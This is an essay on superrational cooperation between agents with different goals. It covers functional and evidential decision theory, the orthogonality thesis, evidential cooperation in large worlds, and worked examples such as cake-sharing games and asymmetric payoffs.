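Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. Evidential and causal agents compare acts, whereas a functional agent chooses the output that would have the best results. To evaluate each possible output, it models what would happen if the function returned it, adjusting everything that depends on that output, including the choices of other agents that compute the same function.

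In a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, an agent who follows functional decision theory cooperates for much the same reason as Hofstadter's players. She can be almost certain in advance that she will cooperate, because her reasoning doesn't depend on learning anything about herself from her choice.

Functional decision theory rests on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence: two systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function. Two calculators working out 6288 + 1048 meet this condition even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common origin. If both are also pink, their colours do not depend on each other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and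 the relevant kind of causation is logical instead of physical. The first change alone would not make the twins cooperate, because neither twin's rule physically causes the other's.

Functional decision theory solves less when agents have different goals than when they are twins. A functional agent considers changes to what its function returns for its own inputs. What the function returns for B's goals is a separate quantity, just as 507 divided by 3 is separate from 507 divided by 13. The agent needs a map of the logical dependences between the two outputs to know whether one would change with the other. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has such a map, and they say that how to construct one may be the theory's largest open problem.

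In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a functional agent cooperates with an opponent that shares its decision function and stops cooperating with one that does not, such as a causal decision theorist. The paper adds that a similar function is also relevant, but leaves open how similar it must be. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) finds it unclear what a correct decision theory should achieve in an asymmetric game, even when the agents can read each other's source code.

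Functional decision theory therefore removes the problem of self-knowledge, but it doesn't specify how A's choice bears on B's. An evidential agent has to estimate how likely B is to cooperate under S, while a functional agent has to determine whether B's choice depends on the agent's own.

### When the agents disagree about the correlation

The figure of 0.48 comes from A's beliefs, which B may not share. Suppose B thinks that each agent is equally likely to run S or N but that the two procedures are unrelated. B then sees no correlation between their choices, so even under S it follows dominance and cooperates with probability only 0.1. If A knows this, A's influence on B is also zero, so B's doubt alone removes the link for both agents.

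Evidence may not narrow a disagreement about how two agents' choices are correlated, though it usually narrows disagreements about facts. After A cooperates, it can find out whether B cooperated too, but it can never check its prediction about B for the case where A defects. Two agents could be equally good at predicting everything that actually happens and still disagree about these untested cases, which determine whether cooperation is worthwhile.

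Meulemans and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated games. They study situations in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs and never observes anything that contradicts them. In some of these situations, the agents' behaviour would not be an equilibrium under any shared view of how the others would respond to a deviation. This doesn't happen when agents treat the others' current choices as independent of their own.

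Even exact copies can defect forever if they start out thinking it too unlikely that they are copies. In another of the paper's examples, two copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would keep defecting for as long as its opponent did. If α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*), the copies may defect at first, but their matching defections eventually convince each that the other is more likely than not a copy, and both switch to cooperation for good. Otherwise they never cooperate. With *m* = 0.2, the threshold is 1/6, so copies who start with α = 0.1 defect forever.

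Language models also respond differently to the same stated degree of similarity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its reasoning tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at higher scores. Each model gave only ten answers at each score, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

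Some models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of them assumed that it would otherwise defect, while a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. At a score of *p*, the first assumption gives an evidential influence of *p* and the second gives 2*p* − 1. At 40 percent these are 0.4 and −0.2, so two agents with the same information could disagree about whether the influence is positive or negative. Kundu and colleagues' formal model allows for such differences by giving each agent its own estimate of how likely the other is to change strategy along with it, but it covers only symmetric games.

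Some of these disagreements can be resolved. Finnveden distinguishes uncertainty about which algorithm the other agent runs from uncertainty about how to turn known algorithms into probabilities. The first is an ordinary factual question. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test would show whether they are correlated strongly enough to make paying worthwhile. Alice gives a positive result a 10 percent chance, and Bob gives it 50 percent. If the test is cheap enough, both do better by running it and paying only if the result is positive than by skipping it and not paying. This assumes that they agree on what the result would mean, and that running the test is the same choice for both despite their different expectations.

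No such test exists for the second kind of uncertainty, so agreement would have to come from agents developing similar ways of thinking about algorithms. There is some reason to expect this, since the methods that best predict what algorithms do may be few, and agents that share them would probably also agree about many untested cases. Meulemans and colleagues offer a more formal reason. A world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than a world with two unrelated ones, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses gives more weight to similarity. They prove that an idealised prior of this kind always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, but the proof doesn't establish how strong the link is for any particular pair. Disagreement seems unlikely to matter for near copies, and more likely to matter for agents that share some of their reasoning but not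 their goals.

### Whether different goals could make the correlation negative

If A's cooperation made B less likely to cooperate, A would have an additional reason to defect. In the worked example, this would happen if B were less likely to cooperate under S than under N. If B cooperated with probability 0.1 under S and 0.7 under N, instead of the reverse, A's influence would be −0.48 instead of 0.48.

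This couldn't happen with S and N in a prisoner's dilemma, because N already tells both players to defect, and S can only leave that unchanged or make cooperation more likely. But other procedures could produce it. Suppose the shared procedure follows one of two rules for unequal games. The first tells the player with the higher temptation ratio to cooperate and the other to defect, and the second does the reverse. If A finds itself cooperating, it can infer that B is defecting. These rules don't apply to symmetric games, where both players have the same temptation ratio.

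In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator gets its worst payoff, so a procedure that serves its user's goals is unlikely to follow either rule. The rules are more plausible in games where giving way alone is better than neither player giving way, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road.

Oesterheld doubts that agents' choices are often negatively correlated. Suppose you think that about 0.1 percent of the evolved agents who have considered superrationality cooperate, and you then learn that a randomly chosen one does. You would presumably raise your estimate. Some eccentric agents may reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion, but he sees little evolutionary advantage in that. This evolutionary argument doesn't apply directly to AI systems, because developers train them and could in principle train them to reverse the conclusion.

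Oesterheld argues that an agent would fail if it tried to make its choices negatively correlated with those of other agents, so that they cooperate while it defects. To do the opposite of what others do, the agent would have to find out their choices, and it would be committed to cooperating whenever they defected. If its choices were already correlated with theirs, its decision to modify itself would also be evidence that they were modifying themselves in the same way.

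Oesterheld also derives a limit on how negative the correlations in a group can be. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of the number of cooperators among *n* agents equals the sum of the individual variances plus *n*(*n* − 1) times the average covariance between two different agents. A variance can't be negative, and no individual variance is larger than 1/4, so the average covariance can't be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For twenty agents this is −1/76, or about −0.013, whereas the highest possible average is 1/4. He suggests that someone who is unsure whether the covariance is positive or negative should therefore give more weight to the positive case, at least in very large groups, though he grants that this depends on how probable one thinks the various covariances are.

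The limit rules out less when there are few agents or few different goals. For two agents it is −1/4, which allows a perfect negative correlation. In a larger group, the limit applies only to the average, so two camps can still make opposite choices. For example, ten agents might want paperclips and ten might want staples, with everyone in a camp always making the same choice and the two camps always making opposite ones. Each agent then has a covariance of 1/4 with the nine others in its camp and −1/4 with the ten in the other camp. The average is −1/76, which is exactly the limit for twenty agents, so the limit allows a perfect negative correlation between every pair of agents whose goals differ.

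The limit on negative correlation between camps gets tighter as the number of camps grows. If each camp acts as one, we can treat it as a single agent, so with *k* camps the average covariance between agents in different camps (counting each pair of camps equally) can't be lower than −1/(4(*k* − 1)). That is −1/8 for three camps and −1/36 for ten. An agent facing many others with different goals can therefore mostly ignore the possibility of negative correlation, unless it has reason to think its own case is unusual. If it faces only one opponent, it has to consider whether their shared reasoning would lead them to opposite choices.

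## What the independence of intelligence and goals implies

The worked example assumed that A and B could share a decision procedure while wanting different things. People usually support this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

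### A claim about which agents are possible

The thesis concerns logical possibility. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He adds that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

Such goals don't have to be reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis requires only that the man could still be excellent at planning.

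Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He sets such goals aside and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other final goal. In one argument, he imagines a super-agent with goal G and impossibly large resources that sets out to design the best agent for achieving G that could exist in our world. If it succeeds, its design is a highly intelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G the super-agent must fail, and that a human society with a million years to work on the problem must fail too.

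But the thesis alone doesn't show that agents with different goals can share a decision procedure, because two agents may plan equally well even though one takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the other takes only one. Armstrong's remarks on utility functions come closer to showing it. If designers build an AI around an explicit utility function, they can replace that function without changing how the AI plans and analyses data. The two versions then use the same procedure to pursue different goals. Armstrong notes that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace.

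### Oesterheld's argument from means and ends

Superrational cooperation depends on a claim about decision theories rather than about intelligence in general, and Oesterheld argues for that claim directly.

1. A decision theory tells an agent how to pursue the goals it has. It does not tell the agent which goals to have.
2. An agent with any goals can therefore use a given decision theory.
3. So agents with many different goals will adopt a decision theory similar to ours.
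4. Agents with similar decision theories make correlated choices.
5. So our choice to cooperate or defect correlates with the choices of agents who want other things.

He illustrates the opening premise with a "donation game for sadists". An experimenter selects twenty sadists who take pleasure only in torturing others and who make decisions in similar ways. They play the donation game, but the prizes are hours in which to torture a slave. If the hours match the original dollar amounts, each sadist gets 38 hours when all cooperate (760 in total) and 5 when all defect (100 in total). Each sadist should cooperate by the standards of decision theory, but morally they should all defect because that leads to far less torture.

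Oesterheld argues that calling a combination of the right decision theory and the right morality "the correct decision theory" would give a sadist no reason to adopt it, because the ordinary decision theory would still exist and serve the sadist's goals better.

The game is good support for the premise that decision theories concern means, since the theory recommends the same choice to sadists as to people who want money. It is weaker support for the conclusion because all twenty players are sadists, so it doesn't show whether a sadist's choice is evidence about the choice of someone who wants to prevent torture.

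### If all rational agents came to want the same things

Oesterheld answers an objection from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts as real as the facts of science. Some realists expect any rational agent who investigates morality to discover those facts and adopt the corresponding values. If using the right decision theory is a large part of being rational, the agents capable of superrational cooperation might all end up with the same values, which would leave them with nothing to trade.

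Some kinds of convergence would still leave agents with something to trade. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being. Two agents could both accept that constraint even if one wanted paperclips and the other wanted staples.

Oesterheld doubts that values converge as completely as the objection requires. Several decision theories support superrationality, including evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory, so an agent can cooperate without having found the correct one. It may therefore fall well short of the full rationality that supposedly leads to moral truth. He adds that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, yet have significantly different values. Their case suggests that accepting this kind of decision theory is not enough to make values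 converge, though two people are weak evidence about ideally rational agents.

Bostrom also points out that an agent might be flawless at choosing means to ends and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts fully. Moral facts might therefore not motivate such an agent, even if they motivated everyone who fully understood them.

If intelligence fully determined goals, agents would have no need to trade. If goals are independent of intelligence, agents can gain from cooperating, but they lose the guaranteed symmetry that Hofstadter's argument relied on. Bill and Rose kept that symmetry only while their ratios matched. When goals can be almost anything, an exact match will be rare, and some agents will be as impossible to help as the Namuhs.

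Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. This restores some of the symmetry between the agents. Armstrong's examples of such intermediate goals include power, greater intelligence and the ability to cooperate with agents of similar ability. If two AI agents both want more computing time, they may describe a dilemma over it in nearly the same terms, even if one would use it to make paperclips and the other to develop medicine. Their stakes may still differ, because one may need the next hour much more urgently.

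### From "can be combined" to "are combined independently"

Even if agents with other goals could adopt superrational cooperation, the orthogonality thesis alone does not show that they will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often confuse the claim that strange pairings of intelligence and goals are possible with the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that there is no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility. The post argues that Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments establish almost nothing about how strong the relationship is. Bostrom himself asserts a relationship when he writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

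The thesis is still worded in ways that differ in strength. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes it as roughly the claim that intelligence and final goals have "no intrinsic relationship", but then explains this as the much weaker claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goals.

For cooperation, we need to distinguish possibility from statistical independence, and both of these from having enough overlap for trade. Suppose a world contains 500 paperclip maximisers and 500 staple maximisers. A is one of the paperclip maximisers, and 100 of them, including A, reason in the way that A does. The number of staple maximisers who also reason that way could vary:

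| Staple maximisers who reason as A does | Share of all agents reasoning this way who want staples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/11 |
| 0 | 0 |

The possibility claim is compatible with every row, including the bottom one, because a staple maximiser who reasoned like A could exist even if none does. Statistical independence holds only in the top row, where learning that an agent reasons like A reveals nothing about its goals. Trade doesn't require independence. It is impossible in the bottom row but may be possible in the middle row, depending on the payoffs and on how A's influence on the other group compares with its influence on its own group.

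There are good reasons to doubt that intelligence and goals are fully independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and values are separate, whereas in living organisms the two evolved together because both serve survival and growth. What an organism learns depends on what it needs. This dependence between reasoning and goals does not remove the gains from trade, because organisms that each want their own survival have goals of the same form directed at different individuals, like the players in the donation game.

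*The Obliqueness Thesis* argues more generally that an agent's goals and mental architecture are related. Goals can reuse parts of the architecture, so describing the two together can take less code than describing each separately. For example, a mind that understands the world through algebraic structures could specify a goal about such structures more briefly than another mind could. If each extra bit of code halves an agent's prior probability, saving ten bits makes the pairing 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times as probable as it would be if architecture and goals were independent. This calculation shows why some pairings might be more common, but not by how much, because developers do not draw AI systems at random from such a prior.

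The essay also questions whether agents divide neatly into a procedure and a set of goals. If an agent maximises expected utility, we can double the probability it gives to every world where it rains, rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one, and halve the utility of every outcome in the rainy worlds without changing how it ranks its acts. The same behaviour therefore fits different combinations of beliefs and goals, so an observer who knows only how two agents behave cannot always tell whether they differ in what they want or in what they believe.

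More recently, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that we should not expect a reflective, self-improving AI to keep a thin goal that emerged in training. This too is a claim about likelihood, so Armstrong's argument about what can exist does not refute it.

### Whether agents who reason like you want what you want

These dependences concern intelligence and goals in general, but trade faces a more specific threat. Even if good reasoners have all kinds of values, the few agents whose reasoning is similar enough to yours to correlate with it might mostly share your values. A very close match in reasoning usually has a cause, such as a shared upbringing or training, which may also have shaped the agents' values.

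Jim Buhler made a case of this kind in a post written in June 2023. His target is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that similar agents with different values, who cannot interact, should each take the others' values into account. Oesterheld's multiverse-wide cooperation is the same idea under an earlier name. Buhler accepts the proposal in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. He argues that two agents' decisions are correlated only if

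- their decision theories are compatible,
- they process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs, given the same evidence, about whether they are correlated, and
- the evidence they have actually seen is compatible enough to lead them to those beliefs.

Oesterheld's argument covers only decision theories. Buhler agrees that an agent needn't share your values to share your decision theory, but he thinks the conditions on beliefs and evidence are much harder to meet. He imagines Alice, who wants to reduce the risk of extreme future suffering. Her beliefs depend on her mood and on the voice and status of whoever tells her something. If two versions of Alice heard the same fact on different days from different people, their beliefs might no longer be linked.

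He compares agents to animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. He expects agents who meet all three conditions to have a common origin too, which tends to give them common values. Alice should therefore assume that the agents she correlates with either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict. In the first case she has little to trade, and in the second she risks giving something up to help agents who were never going to help her.

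The fragility of Alice's beliefs is only part of the argument. If a different messenger can break the link between two versions of Alice, fragility weakens her influence on agents who share her values as well as on those who don't. Only the argument from common origins gives her a reason to think she has less influence on agents who don't share her values. For simplicity, Buhler also treats correlation as all or nothing, which leaves out the possibility of a weak but useful link. He warned that he had stated his views more strongly than he held them, and that they may have changed since.

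Another objection to his conditions on beliefs is that how two agents reached their beliefs seems irrelevant. If they hold the same beliefs and apply the same decision procedure to them, each should expect the other to choose as it does, even if they used different evidence and methods. The objection works when the agents' beliefs about their similarity are correct, but those beliefs can be false. Alice might believe she is correlated with a program that always cooperates. Both would then cooperate, but she could have inferred nothing about the program's choice from her own. How the agents came to their beliefs matters mainly as evidence about whether those beliefs are true.

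Buhler thinks DiGiovanni's (2025) essay *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* makes the same case better. The essay argues for scepticism about ECL as a guide for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with agents who share their values than with those who don't. In a note linking to the essay, DiGiovanni wrote that it "basically holds up", subject to the disclaimers at its start.

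The earlier example with procedures S and N shows how such a gap can arise. When the two agents were certain to share a procedure, A's influence was 0.48 on an agent with B's goals and 0.64 on an agent with A's own goals. Now suppose an agent with A's goals shares A's procedure with probability 0.9, and an agent with B's goals does so with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the other agent's procedure is an independent draw, equally likely to be S or N. If the chances of cooperating under each procedure stay the same, A's influence is 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 on an agent with its own goals and 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 on an agent with B's goals.

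The ratio of the two has fallen from 0.75 to about 0.42. Part of the gap comes from feeding different goals into the same procedure. That part would remain even if goals and procedures were statistically independent. The rest comes from the dependence Buhler describes.

### Replies to the argument from shared origins

Oesterheld grants that values and decision procedures may be correlated in practice even if they are independent in principle, but he thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much. Some people expect to correlate only with near copies of themselves. He replies that decision theories are compatible with a very large range of minds, since an agent who uses evidential decision theory can have all kinds of values and methods for assigning conditional probabilities. He adds that firm conclusions are difficult while decision theory lacks an agreed formal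 solution.

The remark about methods is a partial concession to Buhler's point. Two evidential decision theorists who assign conditional probabilities in quite different ways may disagree about whether they are correlated at all, and earlier examples showed that one agent's doubt can be enough to remove the correlation for both. Many kinds of agent can share a decision theory, but the more they differ in other respects, the less evidence each one's choice provides about the others' choices.

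Several decision theories recommend cooperation, which increases the number of agents who might cooperate. But if two agents cooperate for unrelated reasons, one's choice is not evidence about the other's. Evidential and functional decision theorists both give weight to the fact that similar agents tend to choose alike. If each is unsure how much weight this fact deserves, one's choice can be some evidence about the other's, but only through this shared part of their reasoning.

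Oesterheld's best defence may be that a large population can compensate for weak correlations, including those with agents who have other goals. If my cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion correlated agents cooperates by just one percentage point, I can expect ten million more cooperators. But a larger population also contains more agents who share my goals, and when I cooperate I should expect more of them to make sacrifices to help others. So a larger population does not by itself increase my influence on agents with other goals relative to my influence on agents who share mine.

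Two AI agents that face each other directly can't rely on large numbers of other agents. But they may avoid the other half of Buhler's dilemma, which is having to guess the values of distant agents, because each may be able to learn what the other wants from its instructions or its developer's documents.

The argument from common origins is also less secure for such agents than for humans. The same upbringing shapes both how Alice thinks and what she cares about. But a developer can set copies of one trained model to work for two clients with competing interests, so the copies' reasoning has a common origin while their goals come from separate sources. Agents from different developers lack the advantage of a common origin, and measurements on AI models can test whether their training has made their reasoning similar enough.

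## Which choice by the other agent corresponds to mine

Hofstadter's players all had the same two options, so each could treat their own cooperation as evidence that the others would cooperate. In an asymmetric game, a player may not know which of the other agent's options corresponds to its own choice, even if both use the same decision procedure.

### The cake-cutting case

Oesterheld imagines three players whose decision procedures are strongly correlated. They own different amounts of cake, and each cares only about the cake they eat. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. They know each other's tastes but can't communicate. Each player sends each of the others a box with any amount of cake before receiving anything.

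Sending cake doesn't cause a player to receive any, so a causal decision theorist would keep all of theirs. The table compares keeping everything with two possible exchanges, where S is a strawberry cake and V is a vanilla cake. Each player's utility is in parentheses, on a scale where a cake of their least favourite flavour is worth 1.

| | Everyone keeps their cake | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|---|
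| **Player 1** | 1 S, 1 V (3) | 1 S, 2 V (5) | 2 V (4) |
| **Player 2** | 3 V (3) | 1 S (4) | 2 S (8) |
| **Player 3** | 1 S (1) | 2 V (2) | 2 V (2) |

Oesterheld suggests exchange A. Exchanges A and B are both better for everyone than keeping the cake, as are infinitely many others, but player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B.

To choose by evidential decision theory, player 1 would need to know the probability of each set of boxes the others might send, given what player 1 sends. Suppose player 1 sends player 2 half a strawberry cake. If "the same act" means sending the same amount, player 2 should send half a vanilla cake. But half a cake is also a quarter of all the cake player 1 owns, and a quarter of player 2's cake is three quarters of a cake. It is also half of player 1's supply of the flavour they like less, and the same share of player 2's less-liked flavour is one and a half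 cakes.

Even sending nothing is ambiguous, because it can be either a refusal to cooperate or player 1's part in Exchange A. The exchange can happen without player 1 sending anything if player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, and player 3 sends the strawberry cake to player 2.

Oesterheld compares this difficulty to a well-known one in Kant's ethics, where we have to identify the maxim behind an act before we can ask whether everyone could follow it. He thinks the question about correlation, unlike Kant's, probably has a correct answer, although the answer may depend on an agent's prior beliefs.

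People often find such correspondences easily when they know why someone acted. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob later injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage it with his right hand, because we match the two acts by their purpose. The cake players also share a purpose, since each wants more of the cake they like, but that purpose doesn't determine how much anyone should send.

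### Rules of thumb

Agents that can't match particular acts might still follow the same rule. Lukas Gloor discusses such rules, which he calls cooperation heuristics, in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk. MSR is Oesterheld's multiverse-wide superrationality. A simple heuristic is to help other cooperators' values when you can do a lot of good with little sacrifice, and to avoid harming those values for a small gain.

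Gloor lists many ways in which potential cooperators differ, including how common their values are, how easily others can help them and what expertise they have. He argues that whether these differences make two agents' decisions too dissimilar for one to be evidence about the other depends on how abstractly the agents describe the decisions. Two agents who follow the rule "mostly help those whose values you know best" will help different beneficiaries, but each can still treat its own decision to follow the rule as evidence that the other follows it.

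The agents must also interpret the rule in the same way, and they need a common scale for their utilities to apply terms like "a lot of good" and "little cost". Suppose the cake players adopt the rule "send each cake to whoever likes that flavour most". On the scales in the table, player 2 gets all the strawberry and player 1 all the vanilla, for a utility of 8 each. Player 3 gets nothing and would have done better to keep their cake. If we multiply player 3's utilities by 5, which leaves their preferences unchanged, player 3 gets all six cakes under the same rule. Oesterheld points out that no other choice of scales solves the problem. Once the players know who owns what, at least one of them gets no cake unless two players value a flavour equally on the chosen scales.

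An agent can also be wrong about which rule it is following. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing" and illustrates it with two imaginary groups: Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other cooperators share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual. A Straightforwardist might decide that a quick look for projects with broad support is good enough, and expect everyone else to decide the same. But quick thinking appeals to Straightforwardists because it favours them, and Complicatedists don't have that reason to adopt it. A Complicatedist makes the same mistake if they take special care to protect minorities because they belong to one.

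Both are like Dennis, who wanted everyone except people named Dennis to cooperate. Their exception is harder to notice than his because it is hidden in how much effort they think the rule requires.

### A procedure for finding a joint plan

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, looks for correspondence in how agents decide. He counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, and he proposes an algorithm that agents in very different positions could follow. In outline, an agent does the following:

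1. Consider joint plans, each of which assigns an act to every agent who faces a decision.
2. Keep only the plans that you expect to serve your goals better than ignoring the correlation and simply pursuing those goals. To judge this, estimate how much more likely the others are to follow a similar algorithm if you do.
3. Drop any plan that fails the same test for another agent, using that agent's own estimate of its influence.
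4. Choose a remaining plan that the others are likely to choose too. It should share the gains fairly, and no other plan should be better for one participant without being worse for another. It should also either stand out as the obvious choice or still work if the others choose a slightly different plan.
5. Carry out your part.

In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of money. Each thinks that following the algorithm makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it too, instead of sending nothing. If the algorithm has Bob send *x* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − *x*. Both expect to gain when *x* is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests about $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of 17 cents.

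Alice's $1 payment thus corresponds to a transfer of $2.33 from Bob. They could not have found this amount by looking for an act that resembled Alice's or by dividing the gains equally. If Bob sent $3, each would end up $2 ahead when both followed the plan, but Bob would expect to lose 50 cents by following it, because his choice makes Alice only 50 percentage points more likely to pay. If they had less influence over each other, there might be no amount that worked.

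Finnveden thinks different agents' decisions to follow the algorithm may be closely analogous, because the argument for following it doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation. An agent following the algorithm departs from its own goals only when it expects to benefit.

But the agents need to know a lot about each other's beliefs. Alice's estimate of 50 points depends partly on whether Bob finds the algorithm attractive, which depends on what he believes about her. Finnveden asks whether the method still works when everyone is guessing at each other's beliefs, and whether one agent's rough approximation is evidence that a more sophisticated agent will use a better version.

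#### Procedures that leave someone out

Agents can also choose among procedures, and some may prefer one that excludes others. Finnveden gives a game with three players, each of whom has a button:

- *i*'s button takes $1 each from *i* and *k* and gives $3 to *j*.
- *j*'s button takes $1 each from *j* and *k* and gives $3 to *i*.
- *k*'s button takes $1 from *k* and gives $1 each to *i* and *j*.

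They can also transfer money to each other. If only *i* and *j* press, they gain $2 each and *k* loses $2. If all three press, *i* and *j* gain $3 each and *k* loses $3. The total gain is then $3, so *i* and *j* can't both keep at least $2 while *k* breaks even. The algorithm would look for a plan that is better for all three than no cooperation. But *i* can reason that if it cooperates only with *j*, *j* will probably do the same, and both will do better than under any plan that *k* would prefer to no cooperation.

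This exception is harder to dismiss than Dennis's because *i* needs only the cooperation of *j*, who has the same reason as *i* to leave *k* out. Dennis needed the cooperation of people who had every reason to make exceptions of themselves.

Finnveden suggests that *k* might still do better by pressing its button, if it can take pressing as evidence that the others will compensate it. It could then lose $1.50 instead of $2. For this to work, *k* would have to compare pressing with the outcome in which the other two cooperate without it, but the algorithm compares cooperating with an outcome in which the others probably don't cooperate either. The right plan therefore depends on what the agents assume will happen if one of them declines to cooperate.

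### A commitment to everyone's values

In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred rely on a more general choice. An agent could commit to doing its best, from then on, for the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with. Each agent's commitment would be evidence that the others make the same one, even if they had completely different acts available.

Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that the commitment is natural enough for many different agents to think of it, that agents can make it, and that they will be in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to. They accept that differences in the agents' options reduce the expected value of cooperation, but doubt that the reduction is large enough to make the proposal irrelevant. They also mention unpublished arguments for the opposite view.

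Two agents who both commit to the group's "combined values" may have made different commitments, because the phrase can mean many things. An agent could weight participants equally or in proportion to the resources they contribute. It could also leave out agents it knows little about. Gloor defends a restriction of this kind because studying each additional set of values leaves less time and attention for the rest.

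Agents may also disagree about what they would be giving up. Nguyen and Aldred note that agents can have different ideas of what it means to do nothing. If Bob could send Alice $1 at no cost to himself, she might treat that dollar as the starting point for any deal, while he might count it as part of his contribution.

Some agents may be unable to make the commitment. For example, an AI agent that works for one client may have no authority to use the client's resources for anyone else. Other agents may be able to commit but have no reason to. If the cake players commit to maximizing a fixed weighted sum of utilities after they know who owns what, and player 3 can see that the weights will leave them with nothing, player 3's decision is quite unlike the decisions of players who expect to gain. It is also not enough for two agents to have been alike before either thought about committing, because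 they differ if one commits and the other never considers it.

Agents who share an aim may still not know which of them should do what. In "Platonia five", Oesterheld's version of the Platonia dilemma, if exactly five of the twenty players reply, those five win a billion dollars each. Even if all the players want to maximise the total winnings, that aim alone doesn't determine which five should reply. If they can't tell their positions apart, the best they can do is each reply with probability 1/4, which gives only about a 20 percent chance that exactly five reply.

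In a variant, each player's invitation has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If everyone adopts the rule "reply if your number is 5 or lower" before looking, someone is certain to win, because the players follow the same rule but their numbers determine who replies. But a player who looked first and saw a 17 would have preferred a rule that favoured high numbers.

### Choosing as if you did not know your own goals

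The player with the 17 could still follow the rule that seemed best before anyone looked. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it does what it would have committed to doing before learning its situation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after it sees tails.

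Oesterheld applies this to two agents who are about to gain control of a cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes, and each will press one of two buttons. One sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20 percent more to the other agent. If both flavours are equally likely, the policies compare as follows for agent 1:

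| Policy | Utility if vanilla | Utility if strawberry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sends cake to itself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each agent sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| All the cake goes to the agent who prefers that flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Agent 2 has the same averages, so today both agents prefer the last policy. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing under that policy and would rather have each agent send cake to the other. Symmetry gives it no reason to keep the original policy, because the new situation is symmetric too. With only one flavour available, both agents have a temptation ratio of 6 and an exploitation ratio of 5, so by Hofstadter's argument each should send cake to the other. Agent 1 gives up 1.2 units if it sticks to the policy it would have chosen the day before.

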